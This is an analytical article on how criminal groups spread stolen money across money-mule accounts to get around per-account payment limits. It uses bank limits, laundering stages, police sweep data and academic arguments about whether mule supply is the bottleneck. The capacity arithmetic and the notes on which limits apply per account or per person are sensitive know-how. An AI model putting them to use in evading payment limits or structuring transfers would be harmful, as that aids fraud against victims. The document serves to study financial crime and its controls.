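# Parallel accounts and money-mule networks as a way around per-account payment limits

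## Per-account limits and how money is spread around them

A per-account limit, also called a velocity limit, caps the amount or number of payments that one bank account may make in a set time. Banks use these limits to restrict how much a fraudster who gets into an account, or talks its owner into paying, can take before somebody notices. Criminal groups get around the limits by spreading payments across several accounts, and some have run hundreds of accounts at once. They do this with the help of money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Each account stays within its limit while the group moves far more in a day than any one limit allows.

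How much the group gains depends on the kind of limit it faces, and banks have several.

### Limits that block and thresholds that report

Zelle, a US network that moves money between bank accounts within minutes, has limits that block payments above them. Wells Fargo's *Zelle® Questions* says that a customer with a consumer account can send up to $3,500 in a rolling 24 hours and $20,000 in a rolling 30 days, while a business can send $15,000 and $60,000. "Rolling" means that the bank counts everything the customer sent in the preceding 24 hours, so the count does not reset at midnight. The bank can change a customer's limit at any time, and it does not limit how much a customer can receive.

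A reporting threshold is a sum above which a bank must tell the authorities about a transaction but need not stop it. The best-known threshold is the American one for cash, which is $10,000 in or out for one person in one business day. Roland reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) that lawmakers wanted to raise this figure. Banks also file suspicious activity reports, which tell the authorities that a customer's behaviour may involve crime. According to FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects these reports, a bank must file one when transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it has reason to suspect, for example, that the customer designed them to evade a reporting rule. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts. The report may lead to an investigation, but it does not by itself slow a transfer that takes seconds.

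Splitting a sum into smaller transactions to avoid a reporting threshold is called structuring, or smurfing. FinCEN's definition covers cash transactions of any size, at one or more banks, on one or more days, by a person acting alone or with others, so long as the purpose is to evade the cash report. Other bodies use "smurfing" more loosely. *Project Aurora* (2023), a Bank for International Settlements study of laundering detection, uses it for breaking up any illicit money into amounts small enough to hide among other small payments. The narrow sense is more useful here because a person who divides a transfer among ten accounts may only want the whole sum to go through that day, not to hide it from the authorities.

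Limits also differ in whether they apply per account or per person. If a bank limits each account separately, a customer with three accounts can send three times the limit. U.S. Bank sets its limits per person, according to *How much money can I send or request using Zelle®?*, so a second account in the same name doesn't raise the limit. To send more through that bank, a network needs another person, or at least another identity.

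Payment systems, the shared networks that carry transfers between banks, have their own, much higher caps. The Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, FedNow, raised its cap from $1 million to $10 million per transaction in November 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025). This kind of cap limits the size of each payment but not the total, so a larger sum can be split into several payments from the same account. Banks on FedNow may choose lower limits, and Federal Reserve Financial Services gives the example of a bank that sets a higher cumulative threshold for its business customers. An ordinary customer will therefore usually reach the bank's own limit long before the system's.

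Some limits depend on who the customer is. In August 2025 Thailand's central bank announced daily transfer limits in three tiers: up to 50,000 baht (about $1,500), up to 200,000 baht, and above 200,000 baht. Banks assign the tier based on the customer's risk profile and identity check, according to WTOP's *Thailand requires banks to cap most online transfers at $1,500 daily* (2025). In this check, called "know your customer" (KYC), a bank verifies who the customer is and judges the risk, both before and after it opens the account. Many Thais thought the lowest tier applied to everyone, and the central bank had to clarify that it was only for vulnerable groups, according to The Nation's *Bank of Thailand Clarifies 50,000 Baht Transfer Limit* (2025).

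Limits can also depend on how long a customer has been enrolled. Alma Bank's *Zelle Limits* lists $1,000 a day and $10,000 a month for newly enrolled customers, and $2,500 and $20,000 for existing ones. A network of newly enrolled accounts at that bank would have two-fifths of the daily capacity of a network of established accounts of the same size.

### Mules, recruiters and mule accounts

The British government defines a money mule as someone who moves the proceeds of crime for criminals, sometimes for pay or another benefit. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study for the London security think tank RUSI, uses this definition and describes how people become mules through fake job advertisements, coercion, or romance frauds in which the victim ends up handling money as well as losing it. Not all mules know what they are doing. *Illicit Financial Flows from Cyber-Enabled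 Fraud* (2023), a joint report by FATF (the international anti-money-laundering standard-setter), Interpol and the Egmont Group of national financial intelligence units, describes a shopkeeper in the Philippines who believed she had taken a legitimate job that gave her a share of every bank transaction she handled. Over six months she handled 83 transactions worth 3.6 million pesos (about €58,000), or some €700 each. She later helped the police arrest the man who had hired her.

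A mule account is any account used this way. Its holder may have been recruited or may rent it out, or criminals may have stolen it or opened it under a false identity. It can also belong to a company. FATF, Interpol and the Egmont Group describe shell companies (firms with no real business) whose nominal directors are themselves mules.

The recruiter, whom investigators also call a "mule herder", finds the mules and manages them for the criminal group. In the typical organisation that FATF, Interpol and Egmont Group describe, herders collect the mules' bank cards and login details, facilitators above them make sure particular accounts are ready when money is due, and directors plan the fraud, the laundering and each layer's percentage. The directors are in direct contact with the leadership, senior members who take no active part in operations. Even a network that gets round every limit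 therefore has to pay its intermediaries, who know a good deal about it.

### One stolen sum, step by step

Westmore and Owen think it is nearly impossible to follow a real theft from end to end, because the money moves so fast and changes form along the way. An invented example makes the steps easier to see. Suppose an employee of a small firm receives an email that seems to come from a supplier, with new bank details, and pays $40,000 into a mule account. Suppose also that each account in the network can send up to $5,000 a day.

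The next step is fan-out, in which money spreads from one account to many. The limit slows this step, because the first account can send only $5,000 a day and needs eight days to empty, however many accounts are ready to receive the money. In that time the real supplier may well have asked for its money. A network therefore benefits from having many accounts only if the money also enters through many of them. This often happens without any splitting, because much fraud consists of small thefts from many people. Westmore and Owen cite an estimate that between a quarter and a third of frauds cost the victim less than £100.

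Suppose the $40,000 came from eight victims, who each paid $5,000 into a different account. All eight accounts can then be emptied in a day. The money moves to intermediate accounts, often at other banks or in other countries, and may be passed on again from there. These transfers are meant to lengthen the trail from the victims to the thief. Laundering specialists call this stage layering. It comes after placement, when the money enters the financial system, and before integration, when the criminal puts it to use.

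Each added layer of accounts increases the number of accounts the network needs. Moving $40,000 in one day through a single layer takes eight accounts. A second layer with the same per-account limit also has to carry the full $40,000, so the network needs sixteen.

Real mule accounts do empty quickly. Lloyds Bank gave Westmore and Owen data on £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules during eight weeks of summer 2024. Nearly 28% of the money these accounts received was gone within 15 minutes, and a further 25% within the hour. Less than 15% was still there after a day. About 57% of the outflow went through Faster Payments, Britain's instant-transfer system, in 7,631 payments that averaged £532. The system allows up to £1 million per payment, so its cap was not what kept these payments small. Nearly a fifth of the money left through debit cards, including payments to remittance firms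 and cryptocurrency exchanges and spending on food, drink and taxis. A tenth was withdrawn as cash. These figures come from one bank and cover only mules it had already identified, so they would miss mules who move money slowly enough to pass for ordinary customers.

The last pattern is fan-in, where money from many accounts gathers in one or a few. In a Turkish case in the report by FATF, Interpol and Egmont Group, 135 shell companies took in 9.6 billion lira of fraud proceeds (about €323 million), and roughly 6 billion of it went on to a single gold company. A sending limit does not restrict the central account while it collects money, and a bank like Wells Fargo has no other cap on the incoming total. The limit applies only when that account sends the money on.

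Thieves receive less than they stole because the mule network takes a fee. The QQAAZZ network, which held hundreds of personal and shell-company accounts around the world and sold their use to cybercriminals, kept up to 50%, according to FATF, Interpol and the Egmont Group. At 50%, the thieves would receive $20,000 of the $40,000.

### What N accounts can move

A network of N accounts, each able to send at most q a day, can move at most N × q a day, or N × q × T over T days. If an account-day is one account usable for one day, moving a sum S takes at least S ÷ q account-days, or twice that if the money passes through a second layer of accounts.

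With a limit of $5,000 a day and a single layer, the requirement looks like this:

| Sum | Account-days | Accounts to finish in 1 day | In 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2,000 | 2,000 | 67 | 6 |
| $1 billion | 200,000 | 200,000 | 6,667 | 548 |

The right-hand columns understate how many accounts a slow-moving network needs when accounts have a monthly cap, because they assume that each account can send its full daily limit every day. A consumer account with the Wells Fargo limits would reach its $20,000 monthly cap on the sixth day of full use and then have to wait. Sending $10 million in 30 days would take 500 such accounts, compared with 96 based on the daily limit alone, and sending $1 billion would take 50,000. Taking longer still reduces the number of accounts, but by much less than the columns suggest. Sending $1 billion over a year would take roughly 4,000.

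q also varies between accounts, since a new customer may have a lower limit than an old one. If the bank applies the limit per person, N has to be the number of people. A more careful version of the formula multiplies each account's daily limit by the number of days on which the account can actually use it, then adds up the results.

Even that version gives only the maximum that can be sent and leaves out other constraints. Accounts cost money, whether as a mule's cut, a recruiter's fee or the price of a stolen login. Banks also freeze and close accounts, so a network that loses some every week must replace them to maintain its capacity. Accounts under one controller tend to share payees, addresses, devices or timing, so a bank that finds one may find others. Finally, the owner has to be able to use money that sits in two thousand small balances, which usually means bringing it together again.

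The method scales if each new account costs the same as the last, survives as long and exposes no other. Moving a thousand times the money then takes a thousand times the accounts, and these burdens are no harder on a large network than on a small one. The method stops scaling if willing mules become harder to find, or if each new account gives the bank another way to trace the others. The dispute is over whether each new account adds its full limit to what the network can move, or adds less and less as the network grows.

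## The case that spreading money works at scale

People who think account limits barely hinder criminals usually start with how little money the authorities get back. Europol, the EU's police agency, has estimated that European governments confiscate about 1% of what organised crime brings in. The UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC) puts the share of laundered money that authorities seize worldwide at well under 1%. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher and one of the harshest critics of anti-money-laundering controls, found in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that they have "less than 0.1 percent impact on criminal finances". People who hold this view argue that if criminals keep 99 dollars in every hundred, account limits can't be hindering them much, and a group that wants to move more money only needs more accounts.

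### How much the authorities recover

Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, calculated the UN figure of 0.2% by dividing the money seized by the money available for laundering. They pooled earlier studies to estimate that $1.6 trillion, or 2.7% of world output, was available in 2009. For seizures, they used US State Department data, in which 38 of 62 countries had seized about $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering.

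The $1.6 trillion estimate is the weak part of this calculation. Pietschmann and Walker's range runs from $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion, which would put the rate between 0.13% and 0.26%. Counting only transnational organised crime cuts the total to $580 billion and raises the rate to about 0.5%. Pietschmann and Walker warned that no method of estimating laundering is a "gold standard", and UNODC's *Illicit financial flows related to cross-border drug trafficking* described national data as still limited in 2023. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) gives the UN estimate as $800 billion to $2 trillion a year.

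The seizures were also uneven across regions, with more than 80% of the $3.1 billion coming from North America and less than $620 million from everywhere else. Even so, the true seizure rate would have to be five times the estimate to reach 1%. It is safe to say that authorities seize very little, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

Pietschmann and Walker also compared seizures of criminal money with seizures of drugs. Authorities seize more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine. The two researchers asked whether launderers are so much smarter than traffickers or whether the control system is flawed. They suspected that countries were failing to apply existing rules.

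Europol's estimate covers 2010 to 2014. According to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*, EU agencies provisionally seized €2.4 billion a year and finally confiscated €1.2 billion, out of illicit markets worth €110 billion. The 2% figure in circulation counts provisional seizures, which owners may still get back, and the 1% figure counts final confiscations. A more recent working paper by Cyprus's presidency of the EU Council, quoted in Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*, puts organised crime's income at €139 billion a year or more and the confiscation rate at under 2%.

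Europol itself distrusts this kind of arithmetic. Its *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* calls many estimates of criminal proceeds "mythical numbers", a phrase from the criminologist Peter Reuter, and notes that some member states do not collect central statistics on what they seize. The denominator is also income rather than profit, so it includes money that a drug seller has already paid to suppliers and staff and no longer holds.

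In an article for interest.co.nz, Pol relies on the UN's 0.2% and Europol's 1.1%, so Pol's rate is not a third independent measurement. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) compares about $3 billion intercepted with an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, and says businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance. An earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, called interdiction rates an "interim proxy" for effectiveness, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that the data are poorly validated and the findings "cannot be definitive".

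The newest figures concern fraud, which is closer to what money mules do. AMLP Forum, a site for anti-money-laundering professionals, summarises Interpol's 2026 fraud assessment as $442 billion lost in 2025 and $1.1 billion recovered across more than 1,500 cases. The recovered amount is about 0.25% of the losses. The true rate is probably higher, because the losses are a worldwide estimate while the recoveries come from a limited set of cases, which would exclude money that banks returned to customers without involving Interpol.

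Low recovery is weaker evidence about account limits than it looks. Much criminal money is never subject to such a limit, because it moves as cash or goods or through large company accounts. A limit can also work without raising the recovery rate. If it stops a fraud victim from sending a second payment, the victim keeps that money and the police have nothing to confiscate.

The price of laundering would be better evidence, because launderers should be charging more if accounts became scarcer as networks grew. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research on the global controls and found no evidence that laundering is declining or "becoming more difficult or expensive". Reuter called the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched" in the University of Maryland's *Banks' efforts to curb money laundering fail abysmally,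 says UMD criminologist*.

That is the best support for the view that spreading money works at scale, but it is a finding of no evidence in a field with poor data. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, also thought the American regime "seems far from effective" while admitting that its efficacy is hard to measure. A steady price for laundering in general also doesn't establish what happens to the price of mule accounts when one buyer wants ten thousand of them.

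Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises the review, points to a conflict of interest as a reason the controls fail. Governments have handed enforcement to banks, and launderers can be profitable customers. Nearly every large American and West European bank has paid fines for laundering violations, but these seem to have had no effect on share prices, or even a slightly positive one. A network's growth at a bank that was not looking for launderers is therefore weak evidence that it could grow under real scrutiny. Nazzari and Reuter did find one benefit of the controls: suspicious activity reports often help investigators build cases against people who launder large sums. A network with more accounts gives banks more occasions to file these reports.

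### Mules identified and mules arrested

The second part of the case is evidence from a joint operation against money mules, which European police forces and their partners abroad ran every year from 2021 to 2023 with Europol's support. The results come from the European Banking Federation (2021), its *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and its *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*, which covers 2023. The last column is calculated by simple division.

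| Sweep | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Mules per recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 57 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 39 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 23 |

The 2023 sweep involved 26 countries and about 2,800 banks and other financial institutions, and it led to fewer than one arrest for every ten mules. The police work took place in June, October and November 2023, though some reports date it to 2024.

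The US figures look even more lopsided. The US Money Mule Initiative is an annual campaign by the Justice Department, the FBI and other agencies. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *The interconnected world of scams and mules* reports that one round identified 3,000 mule accounts but led to charges against only 20 mules. The company describes mules as "replaceable and plentiful", though it has a commercial interest in this view because it sells a product to banks.

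The sweeps offer some evidence that the method scales, because they suggest that many people are willing to lend an account and that few of them will go to prison. But a bank can close an account as soon as police pass on the name, even if no one is arrested, so judging by arrests alone overstates how many mule accounts survive a sweep. The yearly totals are also an unreliable measure of how many mules there are, because they depend on how many countries took part and how long and hard they looked. Those differences may explain why the count halved between 2021 and 2022.

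The largest American total comes from FinCEN's August 2025 analysis of Chinese money-laundering networks, which serve Mexican drug cartels among other clients. From 2020 to 2024, banks and other firms filed 137,153 reports on activity they suspected involved these networks, covering about $312 billion in transactions. That is roughly $62 billion a year and $2.3 million per report.

The $312 billion is a total of suspected laundering, not proven laundering, and it may count the same dollar three times if that dollar passes through three banks. It also covers many methods besides splitting payments among small personal accounts. The total is mixed evidence, because the controls did not keep suspected launderers from moving enormous sums through the banking system, but some institution noticed every dollar counted.

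### How much money goes through each account

Totals like these do not show how many accounts it takes to move a given sum. Three Indian police investigations from 2026 give both the number of accounts and the amount moved. Indian sources count in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), and the dollar figures below use a round rate of 95 rupees to the dollar.

| Place | Sum | Accounts | Sum per account |
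|---|---|---|---|
| Nagpur | Over Rs 100 crore ($10.5 million) | 104 | Rs 96 lakh ($101,000) |
| Mumbai | Rs 7.42 crore ($780,000) | 22 | Rs 34 lakh ($36,000) |
| Indore | Over Rs 12 crore ($1.3 million) | 122 account holders | Rs 10 lakh ($10,000) |

The Nagpur account carried ten times as much as the Indore one, but much of that gap comes from what the police were counting.

The Hitavada's *Mule account racket Rs 100 crore trail leads to global online fraud* (2026) reports that, in a Nagpur case, more than Rs 100 crore went through 104 rented accounts, which investigators suspect a local man arranged for cybercriminals. This total adds up transactions, so it counts the same money twice if it passed through two of the gang's accounts. The number of accounts is also uncertain, because the newspaper gives 104 as the number of complaints too, and police seized 236 bank cards in the earlier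 raids alone. If each card belonged to a separate account, the average per account would fall to Rs 42 lakh, or about $45,000.

Police in Mumbai began their investigation with the victims. Mid-Day's *Mule account racket used in cyber fraud busted* (2026) links 22 accounts to 42 complaints involving a total of Rs 7.42 crore. One complainant, promised high returns for completing online tasks, paid about Rs 4 lakh ($4,300) into several accounts.

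The sums reported in complaints can be far from what an account carried. They leave out victims who never reported the fraud and money from other crimes. They can also be too high for a particular account, because a victim who paid into five accounts may report the whole loss when only a fifth of it reached the account under investigation.

*Indore Police Arrest 122 Mule Account Holders* (Sharma, 2026) reports over Rs 12 crore in fraud transactions across 70 police cases since January. Nearly 80% of the people arrested were between 20 and 30, and many had lent their accounts for small sums. Some of the leads came from the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, which also keeps a national registry of suspect accounts.

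Mumbai and Indore look almost the same when the money is divided by complaints instead of accounts, at Rs 17.7 lakh per complaint in Mumbai and Rs 17.1 lakh per police case in Indore. The units differ a little, since one case can cover several complaints. Mumbai had about two complaints for every account, while Indore had about one case for every two account holders. The threefold gap in money per account may therefore reflect how many victims the police had connected to each account more than how much money the accounts could handle.

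European figures fall near the bottom of the Indian range. The 2023 sweep found €100 million in reported losses, or about €9,300 per identified mule, according to the full results in a Europol release reposted by a forum user called Gandalf_The_Grey. Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, described a group that recruited "hundreds" of mules and made at least €3 million, mostly by sending fake business emails. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 1,000, that is €3,000 to €15,000 per mule.

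These averages give a rough idea of how many accounts a larger sum would need, whatever each account costs to obtain. They are based on what police found rather than on the assumption that each account moves its full daily limit.

| Sum to move | At the Nagpur average | At the Mumbai average | At the Indore average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 99 accounts | 282 | 966 |
| $1 billion | 9,900 | 28,000 | 97,000 |

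Moving $10 million looks feasible, and the Nagpur group appears to have done it. Moving $1 billion, even at the Mumbai average, would take more accounts than the number of mules police identified in any of the three European sweeps. At the Indore average, it would take more than twice the number identified in all three sweeps combined. The Indore column probably overstates the number of accounts needed, perhaps by a wide margin, because much of the money never appears in complaints. The Nagpur column may understate it because of the double counting.

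### Many networks or one large one

The big totals combine the mules of many groups. If 474 recruiters each manage 23 mules, a police sweep can find nearly 11,000 mules even though no one person controlled more than a few dozen. That would prove that small networks are easy to start, but not that one of them could grow a hundredfold.

The largest single networks are small compared with the totals. The Turkish network of shell companies took in about €323 million, and US prosecutors said one group moved more than $470 million through TD Bank by depositing cash in other people's accounts. It would take roughly a thousand networks of that size to account for Interpol's estimate of fraud losses in 2025, or more than 100,000 the size of the group Eurojust described.

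The Turkish network used 135 shell companies, against 104 rented accounts in Nagpur, and took in over thirty times as much money, so an unusual number of accounts doesn't explain its size either. The comparison is loose because each company may have had several accounts. On average a company received about €2.4 million, and company accounts can handle sums that would stand out in a student's account. The network is good evidence that criminals can get around limits on personal accounts, but not that they can do it by adding thousands of small ones.

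Someone who thinks spreading money works at scale can reasonably reply that one controller does not need to run one enormous network. A thief could rent some accounts from a network such as QQAAZZ and others elsewhere. The recruiters would not need to know about each other, and none would have to manage more than a few dozen people. On this view, the size of the whole market for accounts limits how many a single controller can use.

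Spreading $1 billion this way would still take 28,000 accounts at the Mumbai average. The buyer would need about 1,200 recruiters if each brought in 23 mules, as in the 2023 sweep, or about 500 if each brought in 57, as in 2021. Both numbers exceed the 474 recruiters that police in 26 countries identified in the 2023 sweep. Police surely missed many, and nobody knows what fraction they found, so the market could be big enough. But the buyer would also have to keep all those recruiters supplied with willing people.

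## The case that the supply of mules sets the limit

The best-known argument that a criminal group would run out of willing people comes from *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), by Florêncio and Herley, two Microsoft researchers who were studying stolen passwords. They argued that thieves steal far more bank logins than they can use, because they also need a mule to empty each account. If so, the number of mules sets the size of the fraud, and stealing more passwords doesn't increase it. They developed the argument further in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012).

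The argument also applies to payment limits, although neither paper is about them. A group can exceed a per-account limit by splitting money across accounts only if it can get enough accounts.

### Why a stolen password is not enough

Under Regulation E, a US Federal Reserve rule, a consumer loses at most $50 to an unauthorised electronic transfer if they report it within two days of discovering it. This applies even if they wrote the PIN on the card. The bank has to cover the rest unless it can get the money back.

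Banks offer this guarantee and still keep their losses manageable. Florêncio and Herley inferred that transfers a bank can neither trace nor recall must be hard to make, and that a bank can usually reverse a payment that needed only a password. If untraceable, irreversible transfers were easy, a dishonest customer could move their savings to a secret second account, report a theft, and collect the same sum again from the bank. A stronger login wouldn't help, because this cheat is the real customer and knows every password and security answer.

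A thief needs a payment that nobody can reverse. When Florêncio and Herley were writing, the usual way to make one was through a service such as Western Union, which required the sender to appear in person, show identification and sign. A thief in another country who has only a password can't do that, but a mule can. The mule receives the reversible transfer from the victim's account and then makes a new, irreversible payment to the thief, which the mule can't later disown after signing for it.

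The thief could open accounts under false names instead of recruiting mules. Florêncio and Herley thought the thief would then run short of accounts instead. American banks required a government ID, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch with cameras, and they quickly froze accounts that received stolen money. If each false account could receive five transfers before the bank froze it, the thief would still need one for every five stolen passwords.

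### Who loses the $100

Florêncio and Herley illustrate the argument with a stolen $100 and a mule who keeps 10%.

| | Before the bank discovers the fraud | After |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | -$100 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$10 | -$90 |
| Attacker | +$90 | +$90 |

The attacker moves $100 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $10 and wires $90 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $100 and takes $100 back from the mule. The mule is now down $90, the amount the attacker gained, so the two researchers call the mule the true victim.

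The example assumes that the mule can pay, but many can't. Florêncio and Herley guessed, based on a figure for bad cheques, that banks recover about 30% from mules. At that rate the bank would collect $30 and lose $70, and the mule would be down $20 and still in debt. The attacker has $90 either way, so the argument depends less on who bears the loss than on the attacker needing a mule to get the money.

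### How scarce mules were

Florêncio and Herley's main evidence of a mule shortage is the price of stolen logins. Sellers asked for at most about 5% of the balance, or $250 for a login to an account holding $5,000, which left the rest to whoever got the money out. If anyone with a password could empty the account, thieves would hardly accept much less than the full $5,000.

These were asking prices, though, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of a completed sale. In earlier work, they had argued instead that cheats selling worthless logins had driven down prices across the market. Even a reliable price would show only that getting money out is hard. The 2012 paper names fraud detection by banks as another possible bottleneck, and if detection is the problem, a thief gains less from recruiting more mules.

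The number of stolen logins gives more direct evidence. Researchers who examined Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 banking logins in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed over 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gangs. At one transfer per login, Torpig alone would have needed about 300,000 mules a year, and Florêncio and Herley found it hard to imagine recruiters keeping up.

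They also considered splitting a theft into small payments. A thief who takes $10,000 in a thousand transfers of $10 needs every transfer to go unnoticed. If p is the chance that someone notices any one transfer, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is (1 − p)^1000. For even odds of success, p must be below 0.07%. If p is 1%, the thief would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

That argument is strong against draining one victim slowly, but weaker against a group that takes money from a thousand victims through separate mules, because the calculation assumes that one discovery ends the whole operation. If the accounts have no visible connection, the group may lose only one payment when one is discovered.

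### Too much money or too little

A mule is useful only until a victim notices the theft, so the thief wants to move money quickly. But Florêncio and Herley point out that a large sum may tempt the mule to keep it and give up future commissions. A large sum also makes it obvious to the bank that the money is only passing through. Sending small sums avoids both problems but makes little use of an account that the thief will soon lose. Florêncio and Herley thought managing mules might be harder than stealing passwords.

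A simple calculation shows how this dilemma interacts with a per-account limit. Suppose a mule forwards *a* dollars a day, and at the end of each day there is a chance *h* that the thief loses the mule, because the bank freezes the account or the mule quits or steals. On average, the mule then lasts 1 ÷ *h* days and moves *a* ÷ *h* dollars. At $5,000 a day and a 25% daily chance of loss, the average total is $20,000. Doubling the daily amount raises this total only if the chance of loss less than doubles.

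A limit caps a, so the thief can't make up for short-lived mules by sending more money through each one. Cutting the limit from $5,000 to $1,000 would reduce the average mule's total to $4,000, unless the smaller payments also made the account last longer. Limits therefore disrupt a network more when mules are hard to replace.

### The Zeus and Evil Corp operations

The criminals American investigators pursued over Zeus, a program that steals banking logins, had the surplus of stolen credentials that Florêncio and Herley described. Lawrence Baldwin, a security researcher who secretly read the group's chats, told Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2025), that they were "getting buried in a tsunami of stolen banking credentials". The group built an alert to pick out the most valuable business accounts. This fits Florêncio and Herley's prediction that thieves short of mules would empty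 only the best accounts, although thieves short of time would do the same.

Maksim Yakubets, one of the alleged leaders, was later accused of leading a second group called Evil Corp. According to Krebs on Security (2019), his main role from 2009 was recruiting and managing a continuous supply of mules. Prosecutors alleged that he also oversaw the malware and the thefts, according to the indictment quoted by Courthouse News. Still, finding mules was important enough for a leader to do it himself. American prosecutors also accused another leader, Vyacheslav Penchukov, of coordinating the exchange of stolen logins and mules, according to Security Affairs' *Vyacheslav Igorevich Penchukov was sentenced to prison*.

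The recruiters gave new mules menial tasks for days or weeks before trusting them with money. Krebs thought this was meant to weed out unreliable people, since a mule who turned up late could give the victim's bank time to reverse the transfer. The gang managed its mules through fake company websites, which made it practical to direct many at once, but a flaw in the sites let Krebs read the messages to every mule. He spent several years phoning companies that were about to lose their payroll.

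Turnover among mules was high. When Krebs set out for Texas in 2011 with a filmmaker who wanted footage of mules, he predicted that most would quit, bungle the transfer or stop being useful before the two arrived. Krebs on Security recounts that only one was left by the time they reached Austin.

According to FBI figures reported in Krebs on Security's *Ukraine Detains 5 Individuals Tied to $70 Million in eBanking Heists* (2010), the thieves tried to take $220 million from at least 390 American companies and got $70 million, using more than 3,500 mules. That is about nine mules per company and $20,000 per mule. At that rate, stealing $10 million would require 500 mules and stealing $1 billion would require 50,000.

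It is unclear whether one group did all this. *Cyberthieves still rely on human foot soldiers* (Caldwell and Yost, 2010) attributes the $220 million and $70 million to 390 FBI cases over two years, and only $14 million in losses to the ring. But *Assistant Attorney General Brian A. Benczkowski Delivers Remarks* (Benczkowski, 2019) gives the two larger figures for the use of Zeus described in the complaint against Yakubets.

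About 68% of the attempted theft failed. The IRS's *Conspirator in multimillion-dollar international money laundering conspiracy sentenced to federal prison* describes a similar, more recent case, in which a group laundered $3.3 million from hacked businesses and failed to launder another $5.1 million, a failure rate of 60%. These figures are better evidence that banks can stop or reverse transfers than that mules are scarce. A thief with no mule available would probably not attempt the transfer, so the figures would not include thefts prevented by a shortage of mules.

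The number of mules also doesn't strictly limit the number of accounts, because one mule can open several, though each account meant another visit to a bank with cameras. Caldwell and Yost found that the ring needed full-time recruiters, but also that one mule had opened at least six accounts under three names and another had opened eight under five aliases.

### Business victims

Krebs attacked the argument as soon as he heard of it, in a comment under Threatpost's *Money Mules, Not Customers, The Real Victims of Bank Fraud*. He wrote that the thieves mostly robbed small and mid-sized businesses, which their banks did not have to refund. Herley replied that the paper explicitly covered only consumers, and that Krebs had admitted he had not read it.

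Krebs was right about the victims. Benczkowski also said that business accounts typically lack the legal protection that consumers have. A business that gets no refund bears the loss, which contradicts the claim that the thief is really robbing the mule. The bank's guarantee is also weaker evidence that transfers can be reversed, since a bank that owes no refund has less reason to make them reversible.

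Yet banks reversed transfers from business accounts too. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts totalling about $5 million from organisations, mostly small businesses, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of that. The security blogger jabenninghoff, in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, complained that they had picked the successful reversals. That is fair, but the thefts in the FBI's larger set of cases had a failure rate nearly as high. jabenninghoff accepted Krebs's point about businesses but still thought that getting money out was the hard part.

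### Victims who pay and payments that take seconds

Much fraud now works by tricking the victim into sending the money, not by stealing a password. British victims lost over £450 million to this kind of fraud, called authorised push payment fraud, in 2024, according to Westmore and Owen. Regulation E's guarantee covers unauthorised transfers, so an American who approved the payment may have no claim under it. In that case the thief has less need of a mule to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one.

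In many cases, Westmore and Owen write, the victim pays directly into a mule's account. The thief still needs the mule, mainly to receive the money and hide who controls it, because an account in the thief's own name would lead the police to the thief. The comparison with passwords no longer applies, and a thief may now find it harder to deceive enough victims than to recruit enough mules.

Faster payments have changed how long a mule has to act. In 2010, American rules let banks hold many deposits for up to two business days, and longer if the deposit was above $5,000 or the account was less than 30 days old. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, sets the median time before money leaves the first account at three minutes, based on a case described by Brazil's central bank. At that speed, the money can leave the account long before the victim complains.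 A recruiter who has the mule's login can also move the money directly, which gives the mule less chance to steal it or turn up late.

Thieves still need an account to receive instant payments, but they don't always need one to receive cryptocurrency. A thief can persuade a victim to buy cryptocurrency and send it to him directly, without a mule. For those thefts, the premise that only a mule can produce an irreversible payment is false.

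The bank data that Westmore and Owen analysed aren't enough to establish how common this is. Mules spent about £59,000 by debit card at cryptocurrency services, less than 1% of the £7.2 million that left their accounts. But data on mules exclude every theft that didn't use one, and they don't show where money went after it reached another bank. The mules' spending on food and taxis may also be money that the thieves lost.

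### Finding mules and keeping them

A thief who steals through the banking system still needs an account in someone else's name and has to get the money out before a bank stops it. But the newest figures suggest that such accounts are not scarce in total. According to *Cyber Slavery Infrastructures* (2025), a study of forced labour in online fraud, India identified 376,386 mule accounts between May 2023 and July 2024 that were the first stop for stolen money. That is about 300,000 a year in one country, close to the number of mules that Florêncio and Herley found hard to imagine. By October 2026 India had shared more than two million such accounts with banks and other institutions through its registry, according to *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026).

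Like the totals from the European sweeps, these totals combine many groups, and they may reflect how fast criminals use up accounts as much as how easily they get them. KELA's *Exposing the Underground Mule-as-a-Service Economy* (2026) describes how sellers now offer mule accounts as a service, but someone still has to find people to act as mules.

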